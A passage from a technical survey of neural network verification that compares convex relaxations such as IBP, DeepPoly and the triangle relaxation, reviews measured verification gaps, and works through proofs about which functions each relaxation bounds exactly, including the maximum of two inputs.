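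Semidefinite relaxations and constraints on several neurons can get past the single-neuron limit because they can represent how the neurons of a layer vary together. Branch and bound can do so by splitting the range of an unstable neuron so that the ReLU is linear on each part. Salman and colleagues exclude all three from their framework, along with methods that bound how fast the network's output can change with its input. They expect every alternative to trade speed against accuracy.

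### Later measurements

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 on a public set of networks, using the first 1,000 test images except those the network misclassified. On the 6x100 MNIST network with ε = 0.026, the full triangle verified 201 images and DeepPoly verified 160, while an attack failed on 842. A stronger attack might break some of the 641 images the triangle left undecided, but adding constraints on each neuron's separate inputs raised the number verified to 429, so at least a third of the undecided images were robust. On a larger convolutional network with certified training, the full triangle verified 743 out of a possible 831, which again shows how much the gap depends on training.

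Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, ran the full triangle relaxation against a different kind of change, one that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. They used 200 images per network. On a small MNIST network, the share of images verified was:

- 1.5% with α-CROWN
- 9% with the full triangle
- 36% with β-CROWN, which adds case splitting
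- 53% with a semidefinite relaxation

PGD attacks set an upper limit of 54% on the images any method could verify, so almost all of the gap on this network comes from the triangle relaxation rather than from a weak attack. On a CIFAR-10 network, α-CROWN and the full triangle both verified 24.5% of images, against an upper limit of 47%, but α-CROWN took about 6 seconds per image and the full triangle took about 18 minutes.

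These gaps are not directly comparable with those of Salman and colleagues, because perturbations bounded in Euclidean length are especially hard for single-neuron methods. Bounding each coordinate separately gives a box, and the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The full relaxation also still takes a lot of computation, and Chiu and colleagues report results for it on only three of their nine networks.

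*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared fast bounds with the exact minimum of the classification margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds a rival's, when each pixel can change by up to ε. On ten MNIST images with ε = 0.01, α-CROWN's bound was off by 7% of the true margin on average. With ε = 0.1, the average error was about 5 times the true margin, and CROWN without optimised slopes did only slightly worse, at 5.75 times. The radius mattered far more than the choice of slopes, as expected, since a larger radius makes more neurons unstable. α-CROWN can be looser than the full triangle relaxation, so these errors are upper limits on the triangle's.

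The error at ε = 0.1 may also matter less than its size suggests. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, PGD found adversarial examples at an average distortion of 0.053 or less for every normally trained MNIST network. If Li and colleagues' network is similar, most images have an adversarial example within 0.1, so no verifier could certify them. The loss matters in practice at intermediate radii, where the image is still robust but enough neurons are unstable to make the bound fail.

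Papers from 2026 still treat this limit as a problem. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* gives it as the reason to add joint constraints on several neurons. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested a relaxation from the semidefinite family on 100 ReLU networks and matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. A convex relaxation can therefore be much tighter when it isn't restricted to one neuron at a time. They note that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, instead uses branch and bound to make up for loose linear bounds.

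## Functions of one input that each relaxation can bound exactly

The measurements in the previous section are for particular trained networks, so they don't show which functions a relaxation can bound exactly on a suitably chosen network. The most detailed results on this question are for functions of one input. Two general theorems about IBP, one positive and one negative, also apply to functions of several inputs.

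### IBP can come as close as desired

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, asked whether the poor results of certified training at the time reflected a fundamental limit of IBP. Their theorem suggests that it did not. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set, the lower and upper bounds that IBP computes for n on B are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on B, respectively.

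The same network works for every box B. If B is a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The classical theorem does not guarantee precise IBP bounds, because these depend on the network as well as on the function it computes. The paper's example is the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. On [0, 1], IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network that computes this function and the exact range [0, 1] for another.

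The proof builds the network as follows:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. For each slice k, build a network n_k with outputs between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it.
3. Add the minimum of f to δ/2 times the sum of all the n_k.

On a box B, IBP returns exactly 1 for every slice that lies at least δ/2 below the range of f on B, and exactly 0 for every slice at least δ/2 above it. Only slices near the ends of the range can cause an error, at most two at each end. Each slice is δ/2 high, so the error at each end is at most δ.

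The harder part is getting IBP to return exactly 1 or 0, since errors normally build up as terms are added. The construction places a fine grid over the inputs and considers every rectangle of grid points on which f stays above the slice. For each rectangle, it adds a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and drops to 0 before the next grid points. It then clips the sum s of the bumps at 1 by computing 1 − ρ(1 − s). If f is well above the slice on all of B, B fits inside one of the rectangles, and IBP returns exactly 1 for that bump. The intervals for the other bumps may be loose, but they never go below 0, so the sum is at least 1 and clipping makes it exactly 1.

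For example, the paper cuts f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] into five slices, with δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2] and IBP returns [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is 0.8 too low, which is within the tolerance. IBP is still sound, because its interval always contains the range of the network n, which only approximates f.

The theorem also holds for DeepPoly with slope 0 and for the triangle relaxation, since neither is ever looser than IBP on the same network. However, it only shows that a suitable network exists. The number of grid rectangles grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Baader and colleagues note in their later expressivity paper that the networks' width goes to infinity as the tolerance goes to zero.

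### IBP cannot be exact for |x|

With zero tolerance the answer changes, even for a function as simple as |x|. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove the following. Suppose a ReLU network has the same output c at every point of a closed and bounded set N, and take the smallest box that contains N. Then there is a box M strictly inside it for which the IBP interval contains c. ("Strictly inside" applies only to the coordinates in which the larger box has any width.)

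For |x|, let N = {−1, 1}, where the output is 1. By the theorem, there is an interval M = [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, for which IBP returns a range containing 1. But |x| is less than 1 everywhere on M, so the range is too wide. This holds for every ReLU network that computes |x|, whatever its depth or width.

The network ρ(x) + ρ(−x), which computes |x|, shows where the error comes from. Its two neurons output (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Both pairs sum to 1, as does their midpoint, (½, ½). On [−½, ½], IBP allows both neurons to equal ½ at once, so it returns [0, 1], although |x| never exceeds ½ there. The general proof works through the elementary operations of a network. In the simplest case, addition, if several pairs each sum to c, so does the centre of the smallest box around them. A second lemma traces the error back through the earlier layers to a box of inputs.

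The same argument rules out every continuous function of one input that is not monotone. Such a function either rises and later falls, or falls and later rises. In the first case, pick a value c slightly below the peak, and let p and q be the nearest points on either side of the peak where the function equals c. The theorem gives an interval strictly between p and q for which IBP returns a range containing c, even though the function is above c throughout that interval. The second case is similar.

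This is consistent with the approximation theorem, because the error can be very small. If a network computes |x| and its IBP bounds are within δ on every box, the interval M must come within δ of −1 or 1. A smaller δ forces M closer to −1 or 1, but the error never reaches zero.

Mirman and colleagues apply their result to a classifier for three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. The sign of the network's output gives the label. IBP must prove the network robust at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbouring points. The output must then be 0 at −1 and 1, so the theorem gives an interval inside (−1, 1) on which IBP cannot exclude an output of 0. No ReLU network therefore meets the requirement, although a network with one hidden layer can correctly classify every input within these radii.

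Mirman and colleagues see this as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point result alone is weak evidence for that, because it requires radii arbitrarily close to 1. For any fixed radius below 1, the intervals are separated, so by the approximation theorem there is a network that IBP can certify on all of them.

The impossibility result for networks with one hidden layer holds even when the intervals do not touch. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify such a network on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up), which is nine or more for a radius of ½. The output has to turn around repeatedly, and in a single layer this requires neurons whose slopes partly cancel. IBP adds the absolute values of the slopes, and this sum grows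 with the number of turns. Deeper networks avoid the problem because they can clip intermediate results.

These impossibility results also depend on the activation function and on exact arithmetic. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not carry over in the same form to activations that are not monotone. For example, a network whose activation is the absolute value computes |x| with one neuron, which an interval rule can bound exactly. In their preliminary experiments, however, such activations did not make networks easier to train or verify. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that, in floating-point arithmetic, interval analysis can be exact for any target function once its values are rounded to floating-point numbers. This does not contradict the impossibility proof for |x|, which assumes real numbers and exact addition.

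### Finding a network that IBP can bound

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can convert every accurate network into one that IBP can bound well, even though such networks exist.

For networks with inputs in [0, 1]^m and outputs in [0, 1], the problem is to find an interval whose ends are within δ of the true minimum and maximum output. If δ is at least ½, the interval [½, ½] is always a valid answer. For every smaller δ, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. The NP-hardness proof turns a 3SAT formula into a network whose maximum output is above ½ + δ if the formula has a solution and at most ½ − δ otherwise. An upper bound within δ of the maximum is therefore above ½ exactly when the formula has a solution.

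A fast conversion method would solve this problem, because one pass of IBP over the converted network would give the required interval. Conversion remains hard even if the starting network already computes the right function. Like the hardness results for exact verification, this result is about the worst case. It also concerns bounds over the whole input cube, whereas robustness certification uses small boxes around particular inputs. It therefore does not imply that training must fail on a given image dataset.

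Wang and colleagues also extend the approximation theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. Their proof requires only that copies of the activation can be combined into a non-decreasing function that levels off at both ends. For the ReLU ρ, one such function is ρ(1 − ρ(−x)), which is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise nearly vertical, and two shifted copies then form the sides of a bump. With ReLUs, each bump uses 4m + 2 neurons for m inputs, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier construction, but the number of bumps is still exponential.

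### Monotone functions are exact under IBP

The doctoral thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the approximation theorem cannot rank the relaxations above, because it holds for all of them, and that the impossibility result for two inputs does not separate the single-neuron relaxations, because even the triangle fails there. The relaxations differ when the function has one input and the bounds must be exact on every interval. Baader and colleagues study this case for CPWL functions on a bounded interval.

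Their basic building block is a ramp that stays at 0 up to x₀, rises in a straight line to β at x₁ and then stays at β:

φ(x) = β − ρ(β − (β/(x₁ − x₀))·ρ(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU raises negative values to 0, and the outer one caps values at β. Each step takes a single number and either preserves or reverses order, so IBP only has to track the interval's endpoints. On [l, u] it returns exactly [φ(l), φ(u)].

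An increasing CPWL function is a constant plus one ramp for each segment. All the ramps are smallest at l and largest at u, so adding their intervals gives exactly [f(l), f(u)]. If f is decreasing, the same construction works for −f. Together with the impossibility result above, this shows that IBP can bound a CPWL function of one input exactly if and only if the function is monotone.

For IBP to bound the ramp from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 exactly, the two ReLUs must be applied in sequence. On the input interval [0, 2], the sequential form 1 − ρ(1 − ρ(x)) gives the exact range [0, 1]. The same function can be written as ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), with both ReLUs in one layer, but IBP then subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and returns [−1, 2]. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks with a single hidden layer cannot give exact IBP bounds for all monotone CPWL functions.

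### Convex functions and the choice of signs

The slope of a convex CPWL function increases at every breakpoint. If the breakpoints are x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and the slope increases by γᵢ at xᵢ, then

f(x) = b + c·x + Σ γᵢ·ρ(±(x − xᵢ)),

where each neuron can have either sign. With a plus sign the neuron is active to the right of its breakpoint, and with a minus sign it is active to the left. Switching the sign changes only the linear part of the function, because ρ(v) − ρ(−v) = v, and adjusting b and c makes up for this. A function with n − 1 breakpoints therefore has 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks of this form.

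The function |x| has one breakpoint, at 0, where the slope increases by 2. A network can represent it with one neuron whose input has a plus sign, as −x + 2ρ(x), or with two neurons at the breakpoint, one with each sign, as ρ(x) + ρ(−x).

On [−1, 1], DeepPoly with slope 0 uses 0 ≤ ρ(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For −x + 2ρ(x) this gives

−x ≤ −x + 2ρ(x) ≤ −x + (x + 1) = 1.

The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound falls to −1 at x = 1. The triangle also includes ρ(x) ≥ x, so the output is at least −x + 2x = x. Since the output is at least both −x and x, it cannot be negative, and the triangle returns the exact range.

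For ρ(x) + ρ(−x), slope 0 gives an exact lower bound of 0 and an exact upper bound of (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

| Network for \|x\| on [−1, 1] | IBP | DeepPoly, slope 0 | Triangle | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(x) + ρ(−x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| −x + 2ρ(x) | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Baader and colleagues prove that, for any convex CPWL function of one input, the triangle is exact for every choice of signs. The convex hull of a convex function's graph over an interval is the region between the graph and the straight line joining its ends. When two convex functions of the same variable are added, their graphs and these lines add too, so the hull of the sum is the sum of the hulls. The triangle is the hull of a single ReLU, and all the γᵢ are positive, so adding the triangles gives the hull of the whole function.

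With slope 0, the signs affect whether the bound is exact. Suppose the function f is increasing around a breakpoint and the neuron there has a minus sign. On a small interval around the breakpoint, all the other neurons are stable, and their sum is a line with the slope that f has to the right of the breakpoint. Slope 0 bounds the remaining neuron below by 0, so the lower bound is this line on the whole interval. But f is less steep than the line to the left of the breakpoint, so the bound is lower than the true minimum. With a plus sign, the lower bound is the line through the left-hand segment of f, and its lowest point on the interval is the true minimum.

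Neurons to the right of the function's minimum therefore need a plus sign, and neurons to its left need a minus sign. If the function has a flat segment at its minimum, this rule determines every sign. If the minimum is a single breakpoint, as with |x|, the network needs two neurons there, one of each sign. Baader and colleagues prove that, for every convex CPWL function, only one network of the form b + Σ γᵢ·ρ(±(x − xᵢ)) with the smallest possible number of neurons is exact under slope 0. Under the triangle, a function with ten breakpoints has 1,024 exact networks. Baader and colleagues suggest that this larger choice could make training with the triangle more effective, if the optimisation problems can be overcome.

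The uniqueness result applies to a fixed slope. With slope ½, the lower bound on −x + 2ρ(x) becomes −x + x = 0, which is exact. More generally, in a one-layer network with one input, α-CROWN with its best slopes gives the same bounds as the triangle relaxation, because the neurons' intervals are already exact. It can therefore bound all 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks exactly.

All of these results also hold for concave functions, since these are convex functions with the sign reversed.

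### Slopes 0 and 1 have the same expressivity

DeepPoly with slope 1 is looser than with slope 0 on some networks and tighter on others, but the two can bound the same functions exactly. The proof by Baader and colleagues uses the identity

ρ(x) = x + ρ(−x).

With slope 1, the lower bound on ρ(−x) is −x, so the lower bound on the right-hand side is x − x = 0, the same bound that slope 0 gives for ρ(x). The upper bounds also agree, because on [l, u] the upper line for ρ(−x) is −l(u − x)/(u − l), and adding x gives u(x − l)/(u − l), the usual upper line for ρ(x).

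Replacing every ReLU in this way turns a network that is exact under slope 0 into one that is exact under slope 1, and vice versa. The new network needs a connection that carries x around the ReLU, which the paper's definition of a network allows. The argument holds for any number of inputs.

### A joint hull is exact for every CPWL function

If the slope can decrease as well as increase, some of the γᵢ are negative and the argument about adding hulls no longer works. An example is the "hat" function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and is 0 everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer computes it as

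ρ(x + 1) − 2ρ(x) + ρ(x − 1).

On [−2, 2], the triangle relaxation returns the bounds [−1, 2]. The upper bound is reached at x = 0, where the upper lines allow the first and third neurons to output 1.5 and 0.5 while the second outputs 0, for a total of 2.

A multi-neuron relaxation that takes the convex hull of all three neurons together does not allow this combination. As x varies over the interval, the input and the three neurons' outputs trace a path of straight segments, with corners only where a neuron switches. The joint hull is the convex hull of the path's corners and two ends. The network's output is linear in these values, so its minimum and maximum over the hull occur at corners or ends, all of which correspond to actual inputs. For the hat, the network's outputs at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives the exact range [0, 1].

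The same reasoning works for any CPWL function of one input, because a network with a single hidden layer can compute every such function. Baader and colleagues conclude that a relaxation taking the hull of the whole layer is exact for all of these functions.

### Which entries remain undecided

The table summarises what each relaxation can bound exactly on every interval, given a suitable network.

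| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All CPWL functions of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | Only the monotone ones | No |
| DeepPoly, slope 0 | Yes | Yes, with one suitable smallest network | Not settled by Baader and colleagues |
| DeepPoly, slope 1 | Yes | Yes, after replacing each ReLU | Not settled by Baader and colleagues |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes, with any choice of signs | Not settled by Baader and colleagues |
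| Joint hull of one layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No later paper appears to have settled the three undecided entries. The positive result of Mao and colleagues for all CPWL functions needs a multi-neuron relaxation, so it does not cover DeepPoly or the triangle. The two DeepPoly entries must have the same answer because of the replacement of ReLUs described above. A positive answer for DeepPoly with slope 0 would also imply one for the triangle, which is never looser.

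A relaxation can be inexact on one network and exact on another that computes the same function. The hat function, which is not monotone, convex or concave, is an example. The triangle is inexact on its one-layer network, but the function also equals ρ(1 − ρ(x) − ρ(−x)), which uses two layers. Both slope 0 and the triangle find the exact range of ρ(x) + ρ(−x) on every interval, and therefore of 1 − |x|. The last ReLU is non-decreasing, so its range is exact too. A proof that the triangle cannot exactly bound some CPWL function of one input would have to cover every network that computes that function.

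## Why no single-neuron relaxation is exact for the maximum of two inputs

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on all boxes. No CPWL function of one input is known to have this limitation.

The theorem covers networks of any depth and width, including those with connections that skip layers. The triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, so IBP, zonotopes and DeepPoly/CROWN are not exact either, and neither is α-CROWN, even with the best choice of slopes.

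This is surprising because the maximum is easy to bound by other means. It is convex, and it never decreases when either input grows. The second property means that it is smallest at the lower left corner of a box and largest at the upper right corner, so running the network on those two inputs gives the exact range. With one input, this property was enough even for IBP, because a sum of ramps that all rise together can form any increasing CPWL function. The theorem implies that no network built only from quantities that rise together can compute the maximum of two inputs, so the network must somewhere subtract one input's contribution from the other's, as x − y does.

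### A point where the network is simple

The proof assumes that some network h computes the maximum with exact triangle bounds on all boxes and derives a contradiction from h's behaviour on one small box.

Let z = x − y. The maximum bends only along the diagonal, where z = 0. The network's neurons may switch in many other places, as long as the resulting bends cancel out or never reach the output. But a finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so the boundaries of these regions cross the diagonal at only finitely many points. Choose a point p on the diagonal away from all of these crossings. Near p, nothing in the network bends except along the diagonal itself, which leaves two kinds of neuron:

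- If a neuron's pre-activation is not zero at p, it keeps its sign nearby and the neuron is stable.
- If the pre-activation is zero at p, it must be zero all along the diagonal near p, since otherwise the neuron would switch at p and create a crossing there. The pre-activation then depends on z alone and has the form γz + αρ(z) for some numbers γ and α.

Stability must also hold in the relaxation, because the verifier uses computed intervals instead of true ones. This is the first place the proof needs a small box. As a box shrinks towards p, the interval that IBP computes for a pre-activation shrinks continuously towards the pre-activation's value at p. If that value is not zero, the interval excludes zero once the box is small enough, and so does the triangle relaxation's interval, which is at least as tight. If the value is zero, the interval contains zero for every box around p, but the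 next step of the proof handles those neurons whatever their signs.

Baader and colleagues then shift and rescale the coordinates so that p becomes the origin and the neighbourhood covers [−1, 1]². This does not change the problem, because max(a + εx, a + εy) = a + ε·max(x, y). The unit square in the new coordinates is a box of side ε in the old ones, with p at its lower left corner.

### Collapsing the layers

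Within this neighbourhood the network can be written, layer by layer, as

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ᴸ + Wᵢ·ρ(hᵢ₋₁ᴿ), with h₀ = b + W₀·(x, y),

where L and R mark two networks with i − 1 layers each, which may differ. Stable neurons drop out of the second term. Those that are always off contribute nothing, and those that are always on are affine, so their contribution moves into the first term. Every ReLU that remains bends only at z = 0.

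The aim is to remove layers without making the relaxation looser. Baader and colleagues say that a network h′ can replace h if, on every box, the relaxed set of input-output pairs for h′ lies inside the one for h. The bounds for h′ are then at least as tight, so if h has exact bounds, h′ has them too. Two lemmas supply the replacements. The first merges a weighted sum of ReLUs that all switch at z = 0:

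Σ aᵢ·ρ(wᵢz) becomes γz + αρ(z),

where γ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the negative wᵢ, and γ + α is the same sum over the positive wᵢ. The second removes a ReLU applied to the result of an earlier layer:

ρ(γz + αρ(z)) becomes γ′z + α′ρ(z),

where γ′ = −ρ(−γ) and γ′ + α′ = ρ(γ + α).

In both lemmas, each side is a function of the single variable z whose graph consists of two line segments meeting at z = 0, so the two sides are equal if their slopes match for z < 0 and for z > 0. The right side has only one ReLU, multiplied by a number and added to a linear term, so its triangle relaxation is exactly the convex hull of the graph, which any convex relaxation of the left side must contain. After the right side replaces the left, all the neurons of a layer also share the same ρ(z), so the new network keeps relations between them that separate triangles would lose.

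For an example, take the two-layer network

y + ρ(ρ(x − y) − ρ(y − x)),

which computes the maximum because the two inner ReLUs combine to give x − y. On the unit square, the triangle relaxation allows the inner difference to be ½ at x = y = 1, where it should be 0. The outer ReLU can then output ¾, which gives an upper bound of 1.75. The first lemma turns the inner difference into z, with γ = 1 and α = 0. The second leaves ρ(z), and the network becomes y + ρ(x − y), whose upper bound is 1.5. Collapsing the extra layer has made the bound tighter.

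Repeating these steps from the first layer upwards reduces any network, near p, to the form

b + w₁x + w₂y + αρ(x − y).

### The one remaining network

Only one choice of coefficients computes the maximum. At the origin the output must be 0, so b = 0. Where x < y, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network must output y, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Where x > y, the output y + α(x − y) must equal x, so α = 1. This gives the running example, y + ρ(x − y). On the unit square, its triangle upper bound is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1.

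The upper bound for the original network h is no tighter than the one for its replacement, so it is also at least 3/2 on this square. This contradicts the assumption that h's bounds are exact. In the original coordinates, the upper bound for h exceeds the maximum by at least ε/2 on a box of side ε.

### Why depth and width do not help

No network design can add neurons whose constraints exclude the false value 3/2. The following argument shows why directly, without using the lemmas.

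The network outputs 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the rescaled square. We assign each neuron the average of its values on these two inputs. For each unstable neuron, the averaged pre-activation and output lie halfway between two points on the ReLU's graph, so they satisfy the triangle's inequalities. The affine equations also hold, because averaging preserves them. These averages belong to the input (½, ½). The averaged output is 1, which the network attains on the square, so this does not yet show that the relaxation is inexact.

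Next, we move the input from (½, ½) to (1, 1). Since x − y stays at 0, the unstable neurons can keep the same pre-activations and outputs, and their single-neuron constraints still hold. The stable neurons change according to their affine equations. Along the diagonal, the maximum rises at the same rate as x and y, so the output rises by ½ to 3/2.

This works for every network that computes the maximum, because it uses only the behaviour of its neurons near p. Additional neurons are either stable there, in which case their equations are linear, or depend on x − y alone, in which case they treat (½, ½) and (1, 1) alike. Writing the maximum symmetrically, as (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2, does not help either. The network

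½·(ρ(x + y) − ρ(−x − y) + ρ(x − y) + ρ(y − x))

uses four neurons and also has an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square. A larger network can have more places where neurons switch, which may force p's neighbourhood to be smaller. But finitely many neurons can't break up the whole diagonal, so some box always remains on which the argument works.

The point (1, 1) is a corner of the square, so it is not an average of other points in the square. The convex hull of all triples (x, y, ρ(x − y)) therefore allows only the true output 0 there. To enforce this, a constraint must use x and y separately, not just their difference x − y.

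### Why the theorem needs all boxes

The proof does not choose its box in advance. It first looks at the network and then picks a box small enough for the network to be simple. A network designed for one particular box can escape the conclusion on that box. For example,

1 − ρ(1 − y − ρ(x − y))

computes the maximum on the unit square and caps its output at 1, because the outer ReLU is never negative. Its triangle bounds on the unit square are exact. On the smaller box [0, ½]², however, the relaxation finds that y + ρ(x − y) is at most ¾. The outer ReLU's pre-activation is then at least ¼, so this neuron is stable and the cap has no effect. The upper bound is ¾ instead of ½.

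| Network | Triangle upper bound on [0, 1]² | Triangle upper bound on [0, ½]² |
|---|---|---|
| y + ρ(x − y) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Symmetric form with four neurons | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| y + ρ(ρ(x − y) − ρ(y − x)) | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 − ρ(1 − y − ρ(x − y)) | 1 | 0.75 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

A second cap could handle the smaller box, but no finite number of caps can handle every box, because each cap works at only one height and there are infinitely many boxes along the diagonal.

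Mao and colleagues write that no network for the maximum on [0, 1]² has exact single-neuron bounds. This is correct if the bounds must be exact on every box inside [0, 1]². If they only need to be exact on the unit square itself, the capped network is a counterexample.

Requiring exact bounds on many boxes is reasonable for robustness certification, since a verifier bounds the network on a different box for each image. Requiring them on all boxes is stricter than any test set needs, because a test set contains finitely many images. The theorem does not rule out a network with exact bounds on every box in a given finite collection.

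### Which functions and input sets it covers

The result extends to the maximum of more than two inputs. If a network computing the maximum of d inputs had exact bounds on all boxes, fixing all but two inputs at a low constant would give a network with exact bounds for the maximum of two. The result also extends to the minimum, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y).

But some nonlinear functions of two inputs do have networks with exact triangle bounds on all boxes. The network ρ(x − y) + ρ(y − x) computes |x − y|, a convex function of the single quantity x − y, and the triangle is exact for it on any interval. On a box, x − y attains both ends of its interval, so the output bounds are exact too. The same holds for |x| + |y|, because the two terms vary independently on a box. Mao and colleagues say that single-neuron relaxations are exact only for functions of one input, which is too strong if taken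 literally. Baader and colleagues prove that these relaxations cannot handle the full class of convex, monotone CPWL functions of two inputs exactly, because that class contains the maximum.

The maximum is hard to relax exactly because it bends across the diagonal x = y and also rises along it. The relaxation's upper bound, (x + y + 1)/2, is largest at (1, 1), but it equals the true function only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where x − y takes its extreme values. For |x − y|, the corresponding upper bound is constant over the unit square, so there is no such mismatch.

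The shape of the input set matters for the same reason. Baader and colleagues also consider balls in the ℓp norm, which include boxes (p = ∞) and ordinary discs (p = 2). For a ball of radius ½ around (½, ½), the true maximum is 1 when p > 1, and the triangle relaxation of y + ρ(x − y) gives

½·(1 + 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This is 1.5 for the box and about 1.21 for the disc. It falls to exactly 1 at p = 1, where the ball is a square with sides parallel and perpendicular to the diagonal. On any set of this shape, x + y and x − y vary independently and y + ρ(x − y) has exact bounds, so the maximum is not a counterexample for p = 1. The printed theorem gives the maximum as a counterexample for every p ≥ 1, but for p = 1 its proof uses a rotated version of the function, for which the set acts like an ordinary box.

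### Exactness and approximation

The theorem guarantees an overestimate of half the side length of some box, but that box may be tiny, so the theorem sets no fixed minimum error. It is therefore consistent with the approximation theorem for IBP, which allows a small error on every box.

The theorem does not by itself explain the large gaps that Salman and colleagues measured on trained networks. An overestimate of ε/2 on a very small box could be harmless in practice, and their networks were not trained to have tight triangle bounds on every box. However, the theorem does show that training a better network cannot close the gap completely for all boxes at once if the relaxation stays the same, at least for any task that requires computing a maximum exactly.

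The argument about (½, ½) and (1, 1) also fails for a relaxation that treats one ReLU at a time but whose constraints can include x and y as separate variables. Such a relaxation bounds y + ρ(x − y) exactly on the unit square.

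## Relaxing one neuron over all of its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax a neuron over its individual inputs and leave out the pre-activation, so constraints can treat each input separately. For a neuron with inputs x₁, …, x_d and output z = ρ(w·x + b), they take the convex hull of all points (x₁, …, x_d, z) as the inputs range over a box. In later layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, and the intervals computed for those outputs form the box.

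### From a mixed-integer program to a convex hull

The method builds on *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, in which Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) sought a better encoding of ReLU networks for exact solvers. The usual encoding uses an on/off variable δ and the constraints z ≤ uδ and z ≤ v − l(1 − δ). When δ may take any value between 0 and 1, this encoding is no tighter than the triangle relaxation.

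Anderson and colleagues use one constraint for every subset I of the inputs. Let pᵢ be the end of input i's interval where wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and let qᵢ be the other end. The constraint for I is

z ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ_{i∉I} wᵢqᵢ)·δ.

When δ = 0, the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms, so z = 0 is allowed. When δ = 1, the right side is at least the pre-activation, because each input outside I is replaced by its largest possible contribution. The empty set gives z ≤ uδ and the full set gives z ≤ v − l(1 − δ). The usual encoding includes only these two constraints from the family.

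With the whole family included, δ is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed region. Removing δ from the description then leaves exactly the convex hull of the neuron's graph over the box. An older encoding is equally tight. It splits the inputs into an "off" part and an "on" part, but needs a separate copy of the inputs for every neuron. For a layer of 100 neurons that takes its inputs from another layer of 100, the older encoding needs 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100.

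Anderson and colleagues report that adding a few rounds of their constraints sped up the commercial solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude on some verification problems. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues eliminate δ from these constraints, which leaves inequalities in only the inputs and the output. A verifier can use these inequalities in an ordinary linear program or in backward substitution.

### The upper inequalities

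The lower inequalities are still z ≥ 0 and z ≥ w·x + b. We find an upper one by starting at the corner of the box where the pre-activation is lowest, with each input i at pᵢ, and moving the inputs to qᵢ one at a time, in any order. The neuron's output stays at 0 until moving some input h brings the pre-activation to zero or above. After that, each further input i raises the output by wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

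Let I be the set of inputs that have not yet moved when h has just moved, and let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation at that corner, with the inputs in I at pᵢ and all others at qᵢ. Exactly one linear function agrees with the neuron at all d + 1 corners on this path, and it gives the inequality

z ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. The inputs that moved before h do not appear in it. At every other corner of the box, the right side is at least as large as the neuron's output. Because the ReLU is convex, the inequality then holds on the whole box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with the two lower ones and the box itself, describe the convex hull completely.

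There are d! possible orders, but many give the same inequality, since only h and I matter. For an unstable neuron with d non-zero weights, the number of possible pairs of I and h is at least d and at most

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of d items. Both limits can occur. On the unit cube, ρ(x₁ + … + x_d − ½) has only d pairs, while ρ(x₁ + … + x_d − ⌈d/2⌉ + ½) has the maximum number, and in both cases each pair gives a different inequality. The maximum is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

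### Finding the one that matters

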